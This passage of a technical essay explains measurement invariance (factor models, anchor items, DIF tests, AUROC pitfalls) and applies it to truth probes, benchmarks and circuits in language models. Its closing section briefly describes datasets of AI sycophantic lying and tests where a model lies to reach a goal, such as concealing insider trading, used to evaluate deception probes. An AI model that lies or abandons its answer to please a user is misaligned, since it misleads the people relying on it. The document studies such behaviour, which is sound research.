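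The permutation test makes more difference at the configural step. There is no earlier model to compare with, so researchers usually check whether the configural model fits well in absolute terms. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that a model can fit badly for reasons unrelated to the groups, such as ignoring weak links that exist in both. In their simulations, small flaws shared by both groups led the chi-square test to reject configural invariance in nearly 20% of samples under the most favourable conditions and in almost all of the largest samples. Shuffling the group labels leaves shared flaws in place, so the permutation test responds only to differences between the groups.

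A flaw in the model still matters when all groups share it. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that factor analysts habitually disregard evidence against their models, and that many published invariance tests start from a configural model that nobody had properly tested. The configural model for the digital technology questionnaire is a mild example, with a χ² more than twice its degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of .083, just over the .08 that Cipriani and colleagues call acceptable. If six latent variables describe the answers wrongly, equal loadings on those six are of limited interest, even if the description is equally wrong for men and women.

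### What the data cannot settle

Better fit indices would still leave a problem that no amount of data can solve. Take the factor model from the previous section, x = τ + Λη + ε, for one of the groups. Now measure the latent variable in that group from a different zero point and in a different unit, by writing η = c + sη*, where s is positive. Substituting gives

x = (τ + Λc) + (sΛ)η* + ε

This has the same form as before, with new intercepts τ + Λc and new loadings sΛ. The average of the latent variable changes from α to (α − c)/s, and its variance from ψ to ψ/s². The predicted average answers are

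(τ + Λc) + sΛ(α − c)/s = τ + Λα

which is what they were before. The covariance between two items is sλ₁ × sλ₂ × ψ/s² = λ₁λ₂ψ, also unchanged. The two sets of parameters therefore make identical predictions for everything the researcher can observe.

The intercepts have changed by Λc, so a shift in every intercept in proportion to its loading cannot be distinguished from a change in the variable's average. Suppose the three questions about immigration have loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and Americans' average answers are higher than Germans' by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Americans may be half a unit more favourable to immigration, or attitudes may be the same and each question may draw a more favourable answer from Americans by those amounts.

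The scale s produces the same ambiguity between loadings and variance. If all the American loadings were 1.5 times the German ones and attitudes had a variance of 1 in both countries, the answers would look the same as with equal loadings and an American variance of 2.25.

This is also why the metric and scalar steps for the digital technology questionnaire each added 19 requirements rather than 25. Changing the variances of the six latent variables can offset six differences in loadings, and changing their averages can offset six differences in intercepts. The tests can detect only the remaining differences. If every item were biased in proportion to its loading, the scalar model would fit perfectly, and the researcher would report a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

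An anchor with a nonzero loading λ fixes both the shift c and the scale factor s. Keeping its intercept the same requires τ + λc = τ, so c must be 0. Keeping its loading the same requires sλ = λ, so s must be 1. One sound anchor is enough to put a latent variable on the same scale in two groups, though several will do it more precisely.

An unsound anchor also fixes the scale, but in the wrong place. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) illustrates this with five pass/fail items of equal discrimination. Three are fair, and the other two are easier for group B than for people of equal ability in group A, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of passing). Suppose the groups have the same average ability and the researcher picks item 5 as the anchor.

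| | True value | Value with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage to group B on items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Advantage to group B on item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Advantage to group B on item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Group B's lead in average ability | 0 | 0.8 |

The analysis now shows group B as more able, and the three fair items appear biased against it. Both columns predict the same answers, so checking the fit does not reveal the error. But the differences between items do not depend on which item is the anchor. In both columns, item 5 favours group B by 0.8 more than item 1 does. Comparing two items can therefore show that at least one is biased, but not which one.

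### Choosing anchors

Researchers occasionally have independent reasons to trust an item, but more often they look for anchors in the data they are about to analyse. This is circular, because they need a common scale to find out whether an item is biased, and they need unbiased items to get a common scale.

A common procedure, purification, starts by treating all the items as anchors. The researcher tests each item, removes those that appear biased, recalculates the scale from the rest, and repeats until the set stops changing. In a simplified version, the researcher sets the scale so that the anchors' average advantage to group B is zero. The five items above have an average advantage of 0.28, so the fair items initially appear 0.28 harder for group B and item 5 appears 0.52 easier. Removing item 5 lowers the average to 0.15. Item 4 then stands out, and removing it brings the average to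 zero and leaves the three fair items.

Suppose instead that items 3, 4 and 5 all favour group B by 0.8, and only items 1 and 2 are fair. The average is 0.48, so the fair items differ from it by 0.48 and the biased ones by only 0.32. The procedure therefore removes the fair items. The three remaining items all have the same bias, so the procedure stops and wrongly keeps them as anchors. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable result does not show that the anchors are sound.

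Regularisation avoids the step-by-step removal. The program estimates a bias for every item, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the biases' absolute values. This penalty shrinks the estimated biases and sets many of them to exactly zero. The items with zero bias serve as the anchors.

The penalty determines which of several equally well-fitting explanations the program chooses. In the original example, the true biases add up to 1.4 and those with item 5 as the anchor add up to 2.6, so the program chooses the true ones. When the items have equal loadings, the program puts the zero point at the median of the biases. In the second example, the median is 0.8. The biases total 1.6 when measured from there, compared with 2.4 from the correct zero, so regularisation gives the same wrong answer as purification.

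Both methods therefore depend on the biased items being a minority, or at least on their biases not all being in the same direction. The first assumption is called sparsity. When loadings can differ as well as intercepts, sparsity has to fix both the unit of the latent variable and its zero point. Wallin and Huang (2026) caution in a companion paper, *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, that the method may still identify only a few biased items when bias is widespread. Other methods allow every item to differ slightly between groups, but they too need an assumption about the overall pattern of differences.

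If the researcher chooses anchors from the same answers used in the later analysis, ordinary confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the anchors as given. Choosing anchors with half of the data and analysing the other half would help. It would not prevent the wrong choice in the second example, since both halves would contain the same three biased items.

### Testing one item at a time

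Educational testers usually check each item separately for differential item functioning (DIF). The Mantel-Haenszel method, which needs no factor model, sorts people into bands by test score and, within each band, compares how often two groups pass the item.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries, A and B, take a vocabulary test, and 540 from each country pass a certain item. The table groups all the test-takers by their scores on the other items. An odds ratio above 1 means that the item favours country A.

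| Score on other items | A: pass | A: fail | B: pass | B: fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 300 | 60 | 140 | 1.56 |
| Middle | 180 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 2.00 |
| High | 160 | 40 | 330 | 120 | 1.45 |
| Everyone | 540 | 460 | 540 | 460 | 1.00 |

In the low band, for example, the odds of passing are 200 to 300 in country A and 60 to 140 in country B, and dividing one by the other gives 1.56. To combine the bands, multiply A's passes by B's fails in each band, divide by the number of people in the band, and add up the results:

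(200 × 140)/700 + (180 × 200)/650 + (160 × 120)/650 = 124.9

Then do the same with A's fails and B's passes:

(300 × 60)/700 + (120 × 150)/650 + (40 × 330)/650 = 73.7

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 124.9/73.7, or about 1.7. Among people with similar scores, the odds of passing this item are 1.7 times as high in country A as in country B. The significance test gives a chi-square of about 26, far above 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. The overall pass rates don't show the difference because country B has more high scorers, which offsets its disadvantage on the item.

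Combining the bands works well when the item favours the same group in every band, which is uniform DIF, but it can miss non-uniform DIF altogether. For example, the item in the previous section had a difficulty of 1 in both groups but a discrimination of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. At an ability of 0, the odds of passing are 2.7 times as high in the group with the lower discrimination. At an ability of 2, they are 2.7 times as high in the other group. With equally many people from each group at these two abilities, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1.

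Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the log odds of passing from the matching score S and the group G, coded 0 or 1:

log odds = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

If β₃ is zero and β₂ isn't, the item favours one group by the same amount at every score, so the DIF is uniform. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with the score. With ability itself as S, the item with unequal discriminations has a β₂ of −1 and a β₃ of 1, so the group coded 1 is at a disadvantage below an ability of 1 and at an advantage above it.

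These methods also have the anchor problem, because the matching score takes the place of the anchors. If many of the other vocabulary items also favour country A, people with equal scores do not have equal vocabularies, and the comparison within each band is unfair. Leaving the studied item out of the score removes only that item's bias. Testers therefore purify the matching score in the same way as a set of anchors, and run the same risk of settling on the wrong items.

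Matching can also fail when the score leaves out an ability that the item requires. If an item draws on both vocabulary and reading speed, and people are matched on vocabulary alone, one group may still read faster than the other. The item will then show DIF even if people with the same vocabulary and reading speed are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group. Wallin and Huang therefore distinguish DIF from unfairness. DIF is a reason to examine an item's content, but whether this item is unfair depends on whether the test should measure reading speed.

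### Partial invariance

Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén argued in 1989 that researchers can still compare groups when the metric or scalar model fails, as long as only some loadings and intercepts differ and the rest are equal. This is called partial invariance. The model for Minnesota and Nanjing that let only "distressed" differ is an example.

To decide which parameters to release, researchers usually use modification indices, which estimate how much χ² would fall if a particular equality requirement were dropped. They release the parameter with the largest index, refit the model and repeat until it no longer fits significantly worse than the model from the previous level. For the simulated men and women, they would release intercepts this way at the scalar step. If two or three items accounted for most of the 273 points, they could compare the genders using the remaining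 items.

With many items, some indices will be large by chance. Six independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Researchers can require stronger evidence from each test, or use a version of the permutation test that compares the real indices with the largest index from each shuffled dataset. Jorgensen and colleagues cite evidence that models built by following the indices without theory tend to fit the peculiarities of one sample and fail to generalise. The items that stay equal act as the anchors, so partial invariance depends on most items being sound.

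*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) applies the method to a long-standing puzzle in American surveys. Political scientists measure authoritarianism with four questions about the qualities people value in children, such as obedience and independence. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on this scale but express more egalitarian views on policy. Zheng suggests that the questions may not mean the same thing to both groups, since valuing obedience could be a response to social vulnerability rather than a wish for social control.

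Across several national surveys, Zheng found that Black and White respondents used the answer categories differently on some questions. The size and direction of these differences varied between surveys, so they are not a fixed property of the questions. When Zheng held the anchor items equal and let the others differ, the gap in authoritarianism shrank but did not disappear. Authoritarianism also predicted policy attitudes more strongly than it did with the ordinary scale.

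Zheng also tested the approach on simulated data in which the true gap was 0.2 and four of the eight items were biased. Averaging the items gave a biased estimate of the gap, as did a model that required all items to be invariant. Zheng knew which four items were unbiased in the simulation, but the real scale has only four items, and Zheng chose the anchors partly by comparing how those same items behaved in the two groups. If the anchors share a bias, part of the gap that remains after the correction could still be an artefact of the questions.

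## Applying the test when the groups are datasets

The tests in the previous section all rely on people in different groups answering the same questions, but two datasets usually have no questions in common. For example, "Paris is in France" occurs among city statements but not among equations, so nobody can compare how it behaves in the two datasets. To test invariance, a researcher needs something else that stays the same across datasets. This can be the set of readouts (probes and other ways of reading the variable), the set of models, or the content of the questions.

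| What stays the same | Person | Item | Group | What the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts | One input, such as a statement | A readout, such as a probe's score | Dataset | Every level, given several readouts or trusted labels |
| Models | A model | A benchmark, or one of its questions | A set of models, not a dataset | Whether the benchmarks share a latent variable |
| Content | A model | A question | Language, format or wording | Changes in a question's difficulty and, with enough models, its discrimination |

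### Three designs

Suppose a researcher has four ways of reading truth from a model: probes at two layers, a probe trained on other data, and the model's own answer when asked whether the statement is true. Each statement is then like a person who has answered four survey questions, and each dataset is like a country. The researcher can fit the factor model to both datasets and add the equality requirements one step at a time, using one trusted readout as the anchor. This method relies on the readouts making unrelated errors, but probes on neighbouring layers will often make the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes end up in the latent variable, so the test could show excellent invariance even if the variable partly measures sentence length as well as truth.

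If the same models take every benchmark, the benchmarks are items rather than groups. Two benchmarks can then have different loadings and intercepts without violating measurement invariance, just as easy and hard questions can on a vocabulary test. The researcher can test whether scores on both depend on one latent variable, and whether each benchmark works the same way for small and large models, for example. Models are also scarcer than people, and many descend from the same base model, so a hundred models provide less information than a hundred unrelated test-takers.

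Matched questions come closest to ordinary psychometric practice. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models the 250 grade-school maths problems in the MGSM benchmark in 11 languages. A model may really be worse at maths in Swahili, so the researchers needed anchor problems to separate differences in ability from shifts in the problems' difficulty. They estimated each problem's difficulty separately in each language, picked the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranks varied least, and used these to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested the other problems for shifts in difficulty. They did not run the same test on discrimination, because it varied so much between languages that they could not identify a stable set of anchors.

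A similar test for probes uses reworded questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook wording to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on three other styles. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. The drop could reflect a change in the loading, the noise or the variable itself, and AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

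### Regression on trusted labels

Labels make the problem much easier. If the researcher trusts them, the value of the variable is known for every statement, and a single readout is enough. Let s be a probe's score, y the label (+1 for true, −1 for false) and D the dataset (0 for A, 1 for B). The regression is

s = β₀ + β₁y + β₂D + β₃yD + error

The intercept is β₀ in dataset A and β₀ + β₂ in dataset B. The loading is β₁ in A and β₁ + β₃ in B. A nonzero interaction (β₃) is therefore a metric failure. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero dataset main effect (β₂) is a scalar failure.

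This method adapts the logistic regression test for differential item functioning (DIF) from the previous section. The outcome is now a continuous score, and the label replaces the matching score. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) credits the original test to Swaminathan and Rogers (1990).

Here are invented scores for sixteen statements.

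| Dataset and label | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, true | 2.5, 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 | 2 |
| A, false | −1.5, −1.9, −2.1, −2.5 | −2 |
| B, true | 3.4, 3.2, 2.8, 2.6 | 3 |
| B, false | 1.6, 1.1, 0.9, 0.4 | 1 |

The midpoint between the true and false averages is 0 in A and 2 in B, so β₀ = 0 and β₂ = 2 − 0 = 2. Half the gap between them is 2 in A and 1 in B, so β₁ = 2 and β₃ = 1 − 2 = −1. The standard errors of β₂ and β₃ are both about 0.21, so chance is a poor explanation for either. The probe responds half as strongly to truth in B as in A, and its scores are higher overall in B.

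The researcher has to test the interaction first, for the same reason that equal loadings are tested before equal intercepts. When the interaction isn't zero, β₂ depends on how the statements are coded. It would be 3 if false statements were coded 0 instead of −1.

A researcher who knows these coefficients can put B's scores on A's scale by subtracting 2 and doubling the result. The averages then match, at 2 and −2. But doubling also doubles the standard deviation around them, from 0.44 to 0.87, compared with 0.42 in A. The rescaled scores can be used to compare averages but are less reliable for single statements.

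With thousands of statements, even a trivial β₃ will be statistically significant, so its size matters too. For pass/fail items, Cichrová and colleagues report that an odds ratio below about 1.53 is commonly treated as negligible and one above about 1.89 as large. Probe research has no agreed equivalent. One practical measure is the error rate in B at the threshold that suits A. In the example, that threshold is 0, which labels every statement in B true, so half the labels are wrong.

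The regression compares scores within each label, so a difference between datasets in the share of true statements doesn't look like bias. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for classifiers in general.

At the configural level, the regression can show that the score still varies with the label in B, but not that it varies because of truth. This is because each dataset has only two labels, and so two averages, and a straight line always passes through two points. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports a relevant example from the chat portion of MSSBench, a benchmark of photographs paired with requests. Calling a case unsafe whenever the longer side of its image exceeded 640 pixels matched 82.3% of the labels. A detector of image size could therefore do well in this regression without detecting danger.

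### When labels have different meanings

The main objection to the regression is that two datasets may use the same word for different things. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), one family of datasets counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and could make people leave a discussion, while other datasets use narrower definitions based on attacks on identity groups. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) lists similar sentences that received different labels in different hate speech datasets. One dataset it describes covers hostility towards foreigners in general, while another covers only hostility towards refugees and Muslims.

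A change in the definition can produce the same test result as a fault in the probe. Suppose a probe's score equals η, the true value of the variable, in both datasets, but a fifth of the statements labelled false in B would count as true under A's definition. The average score of the statements labelled false in B is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 instead of −1, while the statements labelled true still average 1. The regression gives a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.2 in B, which count as metric and scalar failures even though the probe is accurate.

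A second label helps if annotators produce it for both datasets under one written rule. If β₃ vanishes when the researcher reruns the regression with this common label, the original labels were probably the cause. But the new label may also contain errors, and annotators may apply the rule differently to the two kinds of text.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect one to compare them against. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers three imperfect tests given to one population. The three results can combine in eight ways, and because the total number of subjects is fixed, only seven of the eight counts are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of the population with the disease, and each test's true positive and true negative rates.

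Two labels and the probe's true-or-false verdict can serve as the three tests. The researcher can then estimate the probe's two accuracy rates separately in each dataset, without assuming that the labels are equally accurate in both. With only one label, each dataset provides three counts, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. A method by Hui and Walter solves this by combining two populations with different disease rates. But it requires each test to have the same accuracy rates in both populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. For a probe, that would assume the invariance the researcher wants to test.

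Even with two labels, the calculation assumes that, among examples with the same true value, an error by one source does not make an error by another more likely. This assumption fails if researchers trained the probe on one of the labels, since the probe may have learned that label's mistakes, or if both groups of annotators share a misconception. With seven counts and seven unknowns, the data cannot be used to test the assumption. A third label would give fifteen counts and nine unknowns, making it possible to detect some dependence between errors.

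### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 in both invented datasets even though their loadings and intercepts differ.

Pooling the datasets before calculating AUROC can still miss a threshold that fails to transfer. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows that a pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs within groups and the AUROCs between groups, which compare positives from one group with negatives from the other. With equal numbers in every cell, the weights are equal. In the example, true statements from B always outscore false ones from A. True statements from A outscore false ones from B in 15 of 16 pairs; the exception is a true statement scoring 1.5 against a false one scoring 1.6. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.98, even though the probe's threshold from A fails completely in B.

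A larger shift does show up after pooling. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example in which each score is four times the group's number, plus one if the case is positive. The AUROC is 1 within every group, but cases from different groups are ranked only by group number. If the K groups are the same size and half the cases in each are positive, the pooled AUROC is ½ + 1/(2K), or 0.75 for two groups.

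This can change which method a researcher prefers. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty about its answers on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC within every task but the lower AUROC in some mixture of the tasks. When they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task, all 66 reversals disappeared, so differences in scale between tasks had caused them. But if one task really does contain more errors than another, the adjusted scores no longer reflect that difference.

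*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that detects small shifts, the average equality gap. It was developed to test whether toxicity classifiers score comments differently when they mention particular identity groups. The gap is ½ minus the chance that a positive from the rest of the data outscores a positive from the group. For true statements in the invented data, with B as the group, the gap takes its maximum value of 0.5 because every true statement in B outscores every one in A. But the gap can be zero when the two groups' scores have the same centre and different spreads. The regression would reveal that difference if the researcher also compared the scatter within each label.

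A fall in AUROC on a new dataset is still informative, mainly about the probe direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the direction of a transferred probe with that of a probe trained on the new dataset, weighting the comparison by how the new dataset's activations vary. Across 24 datasets, a linear fit on this similarity predicted the transferred probe's AUROC almost perfectly. Multiplying a probe by ten or adding a constant to its scores changes neither the similarity nor the AUROC, so a high AUROC can't establish metric or scalar invariance.

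### Narrow variation and correlations

Researchers also compare datasets by how strongly a score correlates with the variable. *Application of a correlation correction factor in a microarray cross-platform reproducibility study* gives the relevant formula:

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of x / standard deviation of y)

Suppose a probe's score is η plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both datasets. If half the statements in A are true, η has a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with the score is 0.89. If 95% of the statements in B are true, the standard deviation of η falls to 0.44 and the correlation to 0.66. The slope of the score on η is 1 in both. With 400 statements in each dataset, the slope's standard error would be about 0.025 in A and 0.057 in B, so narrow variation in η makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it towards zero.

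*Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (2026) shows the same problem with blood oxygen. In healthy young adults after exercise, the reference readings ranged only from 96% to 99%, so a low correlation with the new device was a poor measure of how closely the two agreed. Correlations between benchmarks will shrink for the same reason if the models compared are all about equally able. Slopes also become distorted if researchers select the inputs by their scores rather than by the variable.

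### Signatures of each failure

The observations that correspond to each level of invariance depend on whether the measure is a probe, a causal variable located by intervention, or a benchmark score.

| Level that fails | Probe | Causal variable | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Scores no longer differ between true and false statements, or readouts that used to agree come apart | Replacing the same part of the activations no longer has the predicted effect, though replacing another part may | Questions that formed one group across models split into two |
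| Metric | The gap between the true and false averages changes size or sign | The same replacement moves the output by a different amount, or the opposite way | A question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply in one version |
| Scalar | Both averages move by the same amount, and the old threshold misclassifies | The output leans further towards one answer, whatever value the researcher inserts | A question is harder in one version for equally able models |
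| Strict | Scores scatter more around the same averages | The effect varies more from one pair of inputs to the next | In pass/fail data, looks like a metric failure |

Real failures often combine several rows. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag unsafe combinations of image and request on one benchmark and used them on another. Thresholds set to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates of up to 79.5% on the new benchmark. Moving the thresholds brought the rate back to about 5%, as it would in a scalar failure, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of the unsafe cases. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, so they had largely stopped distinguishing safe from unsafe cases, which no change of threshold could fix.

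Thresholds that vary between datasets are weaker evidence of scalar failure. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best threshold for a detector of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. This variation might reflect a scalar failure, but the best threshold can also depend on the share of prompts that are malicious.

For causal variables, interchange intervention accuracy does not distinguish the rows of the table, because it records only whether the output changed to the predicted answer. Suppose the log odds of answering TRUE start at −1. A replacement that raises them by 4 and one that raises them by 1.5 both count as successes, while one that raises them by 0.8 counts as a failure. Recording the log odds avoids this problem and lets the researcher use the same regression as for probes, with the log odds as the outcome and the inserted value in place of the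 label.

Some of these correspondences are better supported than others. Testing translated questions for DIF is standard practice in education, and regression with a group term and an interaction has been a standard DIF method for decades. Treating statements as people and probes as test items is an analogy. The algebra carries over, but the usual cutoffs for fit come from simulated questionnaires and have no known meaning for activations. The entries for causal variables are more speculative still, especially the configural one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models could correspond, including having the same function, occupying the same position and interacting with other parts in the same way. Comparing datasets also requires choosing which kinds of correspondence matter. A variable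 that moves to another layer between datasets may keep its function but not its position, and psychometrics has no rule for whether that counts as the same structure.

### Rankings of circuits

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about neural networks, proposes an invariance test for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that researchers believe performs a particular task. Its faithfulness is often measured as the share of the full model's performance that it achieves alone. In one well-known case, a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 recovered 87% of the model's performance at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

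Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* examines whether a score of 0.85 on one task means the same as 0.85 on another, such as subject-verb agreement. It sets out the factor model and the three levels, but in practice its main test is whether circuits keep the same ranking across tasks or sets of prompts.

| Result | Interpretation in the framework |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation above 0.9 | Strong invariance; comparisons across groups are valid |
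| 0.7 to 0.9 | Partial invariance; order is comparable but absolute differences are not |
| Below 0.7 | Invariance violated |
| DIF in more than 20% of items | Substantial non-invariance |

A preserved ranking doesn't justify the top label. Suppose five circuits have true faithfulness of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on both tasks. On the first task the score equals the true value, and on the second it is half the true value plus 0.5. The rank correlation is 1, yet both the loading and the intercept differ between tasks. A circuit with a true value of 0.7 scores 0.85 on the second task, so it appears more faithful than a circuit that scores 0.80 on the first, although it is less faithful. The ranking supports comparisons within each task, but not the claim that one task's circuit is more faithful than another's, which is the framework's own example of a claim that needs invariance.

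A low correlation doesn't prove a violation either. A circuit may really be less faithful on one task than on another, and invariance allows the variable to change. If all the circuits are about equally faithful, small errors will reorder them. The bands are also coarse when there are few circuits. With five, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to exactly 0.9, which misses the top band.

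Dhar and colleagues' study of maths problems shows that tests of rankings and tests of items can disagree. Using data from one language, they selected half of the problems, then checked in another language whether models ranked the same on that half as on the full set. The median rank correlation was 0.949 for models left out of the selection. Yet on average 48.3% of the problems they tested showed DIF relative to English, with a mean shift in difficulty of 1.14 log odds. By the framework's rules, the first result would indicate strong invariance and the second substantial non-invariance. The ranking test was easy to pass, since the half is part of the full set and a random half reaches about 0.96. Still, theory predicts this combination of results. If a problem becomes harder by the same amount for every model, the models' expected order doesn't change, so a ranking can stay the same even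 when every item fails scalar invariance.

The framework's other tests have related gaps. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* compares average scores across prompt templates and passes a metric if the difference isn't statistically significant. A metric can pass because there are too few prompts to detect a difference, and a sound metric could fail if faithfulness really differs between templates. To compare models, Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting the score that the same procedure gives on an untrained copy of each model. That can remove a difference in intercepts, but if the scores also rise at different rates, the corrected scores still aren't on the same scale.

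## Truth and deception probes across datasets

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has a single truth direction, meaning one direction in activation space that separates true inputs from false ones in every dataset. In the factor model, this would be a probe direction with a positive loading on truth in every dataset, and ideally an equal one. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

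In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had small language models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers trained one probe per dataset to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the answer. Most probes did much worse on other datasets than on their own. The main exceptions were three sets of factual questions, whose probes worked fairly well on one another's questions.

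They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs fell below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested probes on statements instead of answers. Probes trained on affirmative statements generalised to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The paper concludes that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on simple statements also generalised to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they mostly did better than probes trained on those questions.

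The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they judged success differently and probed different variables. Azizian and colleagues measured how far a probe's AUROC fell below that of a probe built for the dataset, so a score of 0.7 against 0.95 would be a failure. The other study counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A model that gives a wrong answer often has no better answer available, so a probe for wrong answers may depend on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. A model reading a false statement such as "Paris is in Germany", however, usually has the information to reject it.

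### Negation as a change of sign

The reversed city probe shows what one of these failures looks like inside the model. Poulis and colleagues analysed it with a decomposition that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise, the activations are

activation = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

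Here μ is the average activation in the dataset, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which truth reverses under negation. A probe with weights w then gives the score

score = w·μ + τ(w·t_G + p w·t_P)

The first term is the intercept and the bracket is the loading. For affirmative statements the loading is w·t_G + w·t_P, and for negated ones it is w·t_G − w·t_P. The table uses invented values.

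| w·t_G | w·t_P | Loading, affirmative | Loading, negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | Reversed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Guessing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Right order, weaker response |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same progression. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the earlier two-dimensional picture of truth describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property.

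The early-layer reversal is therefore a metric failure in which the loading changes sign. In the city statements, however, the product τp corresponds to the association between city and country that Marks and Tegmark described. A probe that reads only τp has a constant loading on that association, while its loading on truth flips between the datasets. The flip is a failure of invariance only if the probe is supposed to measure truth.

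The AUROC is high again in the middle layers, but this doesn't establish that the loadings are equal either, as the last row of the table shows. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general truth direction in another model, Qwen3-32B, has an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and negated statements separately. The two loadings therefore have the same sign, but may differ in size.

Some reversals occur even when a classifier sees only the text and not the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another, where its accuracy was 0.00. The order of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false, so a classifier that has learned the order labels every statement wrongly. On the same transfer, the probes that Marks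 and Tegmark trained on activations had an accuracy of 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The probe on the smaller model therefore did little better than the text classifier.

Changes other than negation also affect truth probes. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the probe directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to the directions without the question. They also trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

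### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran the most complete comparison, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built or adapted datasets for five types of truth and added two kinds of lie that separate honesty from factual correctness.

| Dataset | Example or rule |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
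| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | Judgments of whether an action is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model drops its own answer for the one the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie |

They also used three existing tests in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as concealing insider trading. They applied each probe to the activations at layer 33, averaged over the model's response.

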